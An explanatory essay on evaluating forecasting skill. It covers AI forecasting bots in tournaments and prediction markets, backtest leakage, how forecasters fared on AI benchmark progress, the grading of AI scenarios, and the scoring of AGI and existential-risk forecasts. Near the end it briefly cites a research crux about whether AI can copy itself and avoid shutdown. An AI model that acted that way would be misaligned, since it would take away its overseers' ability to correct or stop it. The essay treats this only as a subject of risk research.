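On 5 September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, of Texas, built the winning system by himself, spending less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on it.

The Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck has a large influence on who comes first. Three bots in the top five are better evidence of skill than one, but bots that use similar models and read the same news tend to get lucky together. The scoring also rewards entrants for staying close to the right answer for longer, which helps software that can check the news all day. Constant updating is useful to anyone who wants a current forecast, but a bot could do it without having better judgement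 on any one question. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

Ranks in an open contest also depend on how hard the other entrants tried. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot run by Metaculus finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them.

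### Trading profits

A trader on a prediction market makes money on average only by knowing something that the price doesn't reflect. Profit therefore tests forecasters against a strong baseline, and someone who just repeats the price can pass only by luck. Two cases from 2026 involve Kalshi, an American prediction market. The forecasting company FutureSearch gained 6% on an initial $100,000 between June and September. One of the developers of Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

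If prices are fair, a trader with no special knowledge has at most a $1/K$ chance of ever multiplying her money by $K$. For example, she has at most a 5% chance of turning $1 into $20. For FutureSearch's gain the limit is 94%, so that gain by itself is hardly evidence of skill. For the Preseen developer's gain the limit is about 1 in 55,000.

That would be overwhelming evidence of skill if someone had picked out the developer seven months earlier, but the newspapers wrote about him because of his winnings. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that Kalshi and its rival Polymarket have millions of users. If a million of them bet as boldly as he did but had no forecasting skill, as many as 18 could have matched his success by luck. Far fewer people probably take such risks, so skill remains the more likely explanation, but nobody can calculate the odds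 without knowing how many tried.

Profits also depend on how much a trader stakes on each bet. Stair AI (2026) let 56 AI agents bet on the football World Cup and recorded both their forecasts and their bets. Over 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. To measure forecasting, a tester should score the forecasts against the price at the time of each bet, and treat the profit as a check that someone could have traded at those prices.

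### Leakage in tests on past questions

ForecastBench and Metaculus have to wait for events to happen. Developers who want faster results use a backtest, in which they ask a system about past events and try to hide everything that came later. The danger is leakage, which means that some of the later information reaches the system anyway. In 2025 Daniel Paleka and colleagues identified several ways in which this happens:

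- **Training.** The model may have learned the outcome before the test. Developers usually rely on its stated training cutoff, but a model can know about some later events.
- **Search.** A search restricted to pages from before a certain date can return a page that its publisher updated afterwards. The search engine may also rank old pages by what turned out to be important.
- **The question itself.** Suppose a backtest in 2026 includes the question whether a volcano will erupt before 2035. The tester can already score it only if the volcano has erupted, so the answer must be yes.

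*AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust backtest-based claims that AI matches human forecasters, and cites a measurement that found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks were independent, a system that reads 30 results for each question would see at least one leak on about 39% of questions. Many leaks reveal little, so the effect on the score could be much smaller than that figure suggests.

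A tester can estimate the effect of leakage by removing the questions whose answers had leaked. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.140 on 200 past questions, and reviewers find that it had seen the answers to ten of them and scored a perfect zero on those. Its score on the other 190 is 0.140 × 200/190, or 0.147. If a human team scored 0.145 on the same 190, the system's apparent win was due to leakage. Reviewers can miss leaks, so the corrected score may still be too good.

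Another remedy is to let the system search only pages saved before the question date. This keeps out later pages, but the model may already know the outcome from its training. AI companies now use these saved pages to rerun their systems on the same past events as often as they like, with different instructions. Publishing only the best of many versions inflates the score, just as entering a tournament many times does, so a company should test its chosen version on new questions.

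According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times ran a backtest in July 2026 that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls for what the model had already learned in training. The AI matched the market but didn't beat it, and its written reasoning for one meeting described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Good Judgment points out that its superforecasters were certain of a cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a probability of a little over 90%. Being right about that cut is weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds that they knew more than the market by only about 1.1. The US central bank has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers about 14 decisions.

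### Which questions and which horizons

The evidence is strongest for questions that a forecaster can answer mainly from data series. Many AI systems probably now answer these questions better than the superforecasters of 2024 did.

For questions about news events that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are about level with strong human teams. When Metaculus's spring and summer results are combined and weighted by precision, the professionals lead by about 1 point, with a 95% interval from a 4-point lead to a 2-point deficit. Even a 4-point lead would be only about a fifth of the gap in mid-2025. Parity on these questions matters in practice because AI forecasts are much cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters takes a week's work and sometimes costs more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

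Where a liquid market gives a price, most systems on ForecastBench would score better by copying it. Cassi's system may be an exception, but the evidence for that is about as weak as the evidence that the superforecasters can beat the price.

Conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, seem to be harder for AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to in November 2026 were working on a better measurement, and thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

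Hardly any of this evidence concerns events that are years away. ForecastBench has questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that those resolved so far are mostly short-range. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting several years ahead, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

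## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Superforecasters, whom AI systems have now caught up with on ForecastBench, have a much weaker record on questions about AI itself. The largest scored test of this is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war answered 172 questions. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

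By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
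| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year were at least 30 times too high.

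Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to luck. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no expertise, one that forecasts no change and one that continues the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. On the four AI tests, the no-change rule would have done worse than the forecasters because it predicts no progress.

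### One cause behind four surprises

If the four AI questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give the four results together a probability of about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour.

But a general speed-up in AI raises the scores on all four tests at once. If the pace of progress alone decided the results, and any pace fast enough for the Olympiad gold also produced the other three, the probability of all four results would equal that of the gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The ratio between these forecasts would then fall to 3.7.

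The second calculation is probably closer to the truth. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with the assumptions of Epoch AI's model. The superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts by 6–20%, while Epoch's model used 34–91%. Forecasters who expect such slow spending growth will tend to underestimate progress on every benchmark. The Olympiad gold probably also needed advances in reasoning that the multiple-choice exams didn't, so the four results count as slightly more than one observation. By the earlier formula for correlated questions, four questions count as 1.6 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.8.

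Even one observation can justify a large loss of trust. Suppose a user is 80% confident at first that a superforecaster's general record carries over to AI, meaning that her probabilities there are right. He thinks the four results had a 25% chance if her probabilities are wrong. If he counts the results as one observation, with a 2.3% chance if her probabilities are right, his confidence falls to 27%. If he allows that a reliable forecaster's numbers could be far enough off to make the real chance 5%, his confidence falls only to 44%. If he treated the results as independent, it would fall to about 1 in 2,000.

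The four surprises should reduce trust only in her forecasts about AI, not in her next election forecast. The institute cautioned in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on short-range political and economic questions.

Some of the error came from missing news rather than bad judgement. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist, had been commissioning forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes how a system called Minerva raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50% in the summer of 2022. The tournament's superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, which suggests that many hadn't heard of Minerva at first.

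People who followed AI more closely did better. Steinhardt compared forecasts made in the summer of 2022 with actual MATH and MMLU scores a year later. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, and the crowd on Metaculus did about as well. The MMLU result was far outside the range that forecasters on the platform Hypermind had predicted. Steinhardt acknowledges that two benchmarks are too few to rank forecasters, but the results show that some people could foresee this progress.

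Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from an earlier contest. The Metaculus crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and its forecasts showed no overall bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and concludes that their forecasts were about right overall.

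### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also wanted to know whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

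When the institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risk, all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.15 to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a weak relationship. Noise in accuracy scores based on 38 questions would make a weak relationship even harder to detect.

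There is also a reason to expect little correlation, whoever is right about the risk. According to the tournament's report, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give the same forecasts for 2024, the results can't show which of them is right about 2100.

The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The AI experts' better forecasts may partly reflect which experts chose to take part and stay.

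### Forecasts for 2025

An annual survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, provides a later test. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected answers from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

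| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
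| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks, and it was too high on some and too low on others. For public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much closer than the median.

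The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. The three ratings came from one company and depend on the same models, so they too provide less evidence than three independent observations would.

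Most of these respondents expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. This half was slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, though the difference could be luck. As in the tournament, a year's results couldn't distinguish between people with very different long-run views.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third, graded her own answers on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI. She had been too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. In mid-January, she made forecasts for 2026. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the same blog, she writes that by early March her forecast of how long a software task AI could complete already looked clearly too low.

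### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would shift those events to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

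The 65% combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. One of the graders, replying to a post on the blog Second Thoughts, wrote that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario.

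The graders also had to choose how to average. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and this gave 58–66%. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Announcing a method in April 2025 would have removed this choice. One of the scenario's published graphs, which showed how long a coding task AI could complete, also contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

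To judge whether the scenario was a good forecast, the graders would need to compare its errors on the 15 quantities with those of a simple rule, such as continuing each trend. Even a perfect measurement of the pace wouldn't be enough.

Few gradings of AI forecasts include such a comparison. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report gives no probabilities, so its 48% hit rate could come from skill or from choosing easy predictions. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and finds three major predictions on track, one wrong and four that can't be settled yet. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interviewer calls a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo,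 the lead author of *AI 2027*, "frighteningly accurate".

| Forecasts | Who graded them | Baseline | Questions fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | The organisers | No change, trend and the public | Yes |
| Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts | Steinhardt, who also took part | Other groups of forecasters | Yes |
| Metaculus AI tournament | An employee of the funder, Open Philanthropy | Equal probability for every value in a range | Yes |
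| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Epoch AI and the organisers | Starting values only | Yes |
| *AI 2027* | Its authors | None besides the scenario itself | Published in advance, but the averaging method wasn't |
| State of AI Report | Its publisher | None | Yes |
| *Situational Awareness* | An outside reader | None | No, the grader picked the predictions |
| Kokotajlo's 2021 essay | An interviewer, talking with him | None | No |

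The last row has the most favorable verdict but is the weakest evidence, because Kokotajlo was already famous for forecasting AI when Asterisk revisited his essay. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and a fair test would grade a sample of their essays chosen without looking at how the predictions turned out. Still, a detailed essay that gets many separate things right is harder to explain by luck than one correct bold prediction.

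### Trend lines as a baseline

A forecaster who claims skill at predicting AI should have to beat a simple extrapolation of past progress, since anyone can make one. The respondents' forecasts for Cybench were too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen of them gave, and one likely reason is that they judged how hard the tasks looked without extending past progress. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* credits people who extend lines on graphs with having long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. That is a success for the method, but nobody has counted how many such extrapolations were wrong.

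To extend a trend, a forecaster has to decide what keeps growing and at what rate. Many respondents to the survey expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year. Epoch AI points out that the question's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. Tripling that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the median forecast was, but still far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

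Sudden jumps cause larger errors in trend extrapolation than faster growth does. Minerva scored about 50% on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022. The previous best score was about 7%, and no reasonable trend line through the earlier scores would have reached 50% by then. The forecast Steinhardt had commissioned for that date was 12.7%.

Extrapolating a trend can also fail when scores level off. SWE-bench Verified scores rose quickly in 2024, and some respondents expected them to keep rising to around 90%, where they thought flawed questions would prevent further gains. The scores levelled off at about 81%, and Epoch AI isn't sure why. Extrapolating the log odds of a score instead of the percentage keeps the forecast below 100%, but can't predict a lower ceiling.

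An accurate forecast of benchmark scores may be a poor guide to their effects. Some respondents expected AI's effect on jobs to sharply increase public concern in 2025, but concern hardly changed. A trend rule is a fair baseline only if it specifies the data, starting date and scale before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a grader can usually decide whether the forecaster beats the baseline by choosing which trend line to use.

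### The expert panel and its dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a fixed panel on AI every month since mid-2025 and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists and economists. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes superforecasters and members of the public. No overall score is available yet, but two of its forecasts have already been reached or nearly reached.

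*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The longest were 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' forecast amounts to doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model from Anthropic.

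Another question was when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the median answers were 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. AI systems matched that score in July. Many panellists had doubted that the milestone would mean much.

Both cases suggest that the panel underestimated the pace of progress, but they aren't a fair sample of its forecasts. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes at any time before then, but it can't resolve no until then. The first resolutions will therefore make progress look faster than the panel expected, even if its forecasts are well calibrated. The tournament's Olympiad question has the same problem, because the lack of a gold medal in 2025 would not have counted as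 a surprise. Questions with a fixed date, such as the MATH score in 2024, don't have this bias.

In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress than experts did, but the panel's superforecasters no longer do. They gave earlier dates than the experts for ForecastBench and for AI completing eight-hour software tasks, 2028 against 2030 in both cases. Moving the superforecasters' current forecasts earlier to correct for the 2022 tournament could therefore correct an error they have already fixed.

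The panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), published in June 2026, are still untested. The question defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' dates are often quoted without that assumption. An expert who gave all the median answers would put a 40% chance on AGI by 2050 and would reach 50% around 2057.

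The question also depends on the panellists' opinions, so a forecaster has to predict both what AI will be able to do and what the other panellists will call AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it presented another question about the panel's opinions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. More questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030, providing a somewhat longer test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

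## Weighing a track record when the forecast is distant or the event rare

The superforecasters' skill at politics and economics did not carry over well to AI in 2022. A good record justifies trust in a new forecast only if four premises hold:

1. The record is evidence of skill, and not of luck, easy questions or a test that anyone could pass.
2. The skill covers the topic of the new forecast.
3. It also covers the horizon, meaning how far ahead the forecast looks.
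4. The forecaster is reporting what she believes.

The last three are easy to accept for a forecast of next week's rain in the same town. They are harder to accept for AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability) and hardest for forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

People do have track records in forecasting AI progress, so the second premise can hold for timelines. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that skill at predicting past AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones, but they question what the milestones mean. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little bearing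 on policy.

They compare someone forecasting an AI catastrophe to someone with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her election record is no reason to believe her about aliens. Asteroid forecasts are different, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The comparison with aliens goes a little too far, since the risk from AI depends partly on how fast AI improves, and people have records of forecasting that, though not of forecasting whether humans could stop an AI much more capable than they are.

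The fourth premise is also weaker for forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose an organiser promises a prize in 2100 for the best Brier score on human extinction. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% can collect only if humanity survives, in which case 0% scores best, so she should say 0% whatever she believes. Similarly, a forecaster judged only when a recession happens should always predict one. Her forecast also affects her reputation today. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high estimate has become a way to signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. A low estimate could equally signal good sense to a different audience.

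### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

The best evidence on the third premise comes from forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from specialists and from generalists, who were highly educated people from other fields. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, participants also forecast changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the 25-year forecasts had come due.

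| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Brier score of the base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

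The base rate is a tough baseline here because it uses the exact frequency for each period, which nobody could have known in advance. On nuclear weapons, the specialists easily beat it when forecasting 10 and 25 years ahead, but on borders they did no better than the generalists.

Scores get worse at longer horizons partly because more happens in 25 years than in five. Comparing forecasters' error with the error from simply forecasting the base rate adjusts for this. The nuclear specialists' error was lower than the base rate's by about two-thirds at 10 years and half at 25. For borders, the error was lower by about a third at 5 and 10 years but only about a tenth at 25.

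So some people could make useful long-range forecasts on one topic, but the evidence for this is thin. Only three countries changed their nuclear status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. There were four specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997. The significance test treated 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate observations, although several of them reflect the same event, Pakistan's bomb. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also chose variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, so the result is a poor guide to AI, which changes fast. A median date of 2050 for AGI is about as far away as the longest of these forecasts, and a forecast for 2100 is three times as far.

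Older forecasts do little to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) looked for past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, two sources gave different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

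Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, and few had much incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Their forecasts also usually had no baseline to be compared with. Modern tournaments avoid most of these faults, but they ask about the near future. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were about events one to six months away.

### How many rare events a record needs

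Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. She is wrong by a factor of ten, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to spend on prevention. Her expected Brier score is worse than an informed forecaster's by

$$(0.01-0.001)^2=0.000081,$$

and her expected logarithmic score is worse by

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999}\approx 0.014 .$$

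Telling a 0.1% forecast from a 1% forecast takes about 300 independent events of this kind. A tester could reject the 0.1% forecast if two or more of them happen. He would then reject it about 4% of the time if 0.1% is right, and about 80% of the time if 1% is right.

Showing that the informed forecaster has the better average score takes far more events. The formula used for Gail and Helen gives about 2,100 events with the logarithmic score and 3,800 with the Brier score. The tester now also has to rule out chances between the two forecasts, such as 0.5%, for which the lower forecast would have the better Brier score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for extreme risks because it penalizes people who dismiss them, but here it reduces the number of events needed by only about 45%.

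When events are rare, the less accurate forecaster often looks better over a short record. If the true chance of each event is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 events happens, and a forecaster who said 0.1% would then score better than one who correctly said 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a forecaster who knows every true probability but never forecasts less than 1%. They estimate that detecting this would take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score, and conclude that nobody can detect this sort of exaggeration. But they assume that she and a rival who reports the true probabilities answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, about 100,000 are enough with either score. If the tester also uses only questions that the rival puts below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, and an insurer could collect that many.

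Forecasters can't build a track record on human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 0.12%. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, the odds favouring the second forecast over the first rise by a factor of only 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25.

Such a ranking can depend heavily on a single event. In 1997, Tetlock's proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but a single use would have reversed the ranking. Both groups put the chance over 100 years at about 40%, so knowing which had the better record doesn't help with the longer forecast.

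### Scoring people on other people's forecasts

Organisers who can't wait for an outcome have tried scoring something else. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that divides good forecasters into two groups that don't communicate, and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and report honestly, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. The 2022 tournament used this method for long-run risks.

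In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people answered ten questions about things like oil prices and COVID-19 cases less than a month ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate in their central estimates, and both beat the third. When the scoring covered the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

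This is good evidence that the method makes people try. It is weaker evidence for questions on which trying may not help. What the score measures directly is how well someone predicts a panel, and she can do that in several ways without thinking about the question:

- **Copying an old answer.** Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the medians published after 2022 give everyone an obvious number to aim for.
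- **Agreeing on a lazy answer.** In an example by Karger and colleagues, three forecasters must agree on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can all say zero and all collect the prize. Knowing that one of them always does the work would stop this.
- **Colluding.** Friends in opposite groups can simply tell each other their numbers.

The choice of panel can matter more than the evidence. In 2022, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. To score well, someone who believes the chance is 5% should report about 0.4% if she is scored against the superforecasters and about 3% if she is scored against the experts. As with scoring against the crowd, knowing something the panel doesn't is no advantage. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose these scores as a supplement to ordinary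 accuracy scores in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which is a sensible limit on their use.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A tester can also check a forecaster's numbers against one another today. If she gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 10% chance of catastrophe if that happens, she should give a 5% chance to both happening. Risks over different periods have to fit together too. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance in five years implies

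$$1-(1-0.10)^5\approx 41\%$$

in 25 years. Most of Tetlock's forecasters raised their numbers too little as the period got longer. The proliferation specialists, who were also the most accurate on nuclear weapons, came closest to the formula.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems' results on ten such checks with their Brier scores. The check on conditional probabilities, like the AGI example, had a correlation of up to 0.92 with accuracy. A check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% was much less useful, with a correlation of about 0.6 on one set of questions and a slightly negative one on another. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so that people could compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

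A system that gives every event a 50% chance passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional one. If A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, then the chance of both should be 25%, not 50%. But a forecaster without skill can still pass every check by inventing a complete set of probabilities that obey the rules. Kadane's forecaster, who was certain of rain on every odd-numbered day, was coherent. A 20% chance of catastrophe and a 0.12% chance can likewise each belong to a coherent set of forecasts.

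Paleka and colleagues adjusted a system's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this didn't reliably improve accuracy. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a language model reconcile another system's related forecasts without any special training. This removed the inconsistencies but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained for the task removed most of the inconsistencies and improved the score by 9.3%. That model was given the reasoning behind each forecast, and without it the improvement shrank to 2.7%, so most of the gain came from using the evidence better. Inconsistency is a reason to examine forecasts more closely, but its absence is only weak evidence of skill.

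### Near-term questions that should change minds

Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that should change people's views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in spring 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists suggested by staff at the project's funder and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the 11 "skeptics" were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

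The two groups hardly converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that resolve by about 2030 and should change opinions. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

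They illustrate what a fairly informative question looks like for each side with the following numbers. The two columns describe different questions.

| | Concerned participant | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the near-term event happens | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

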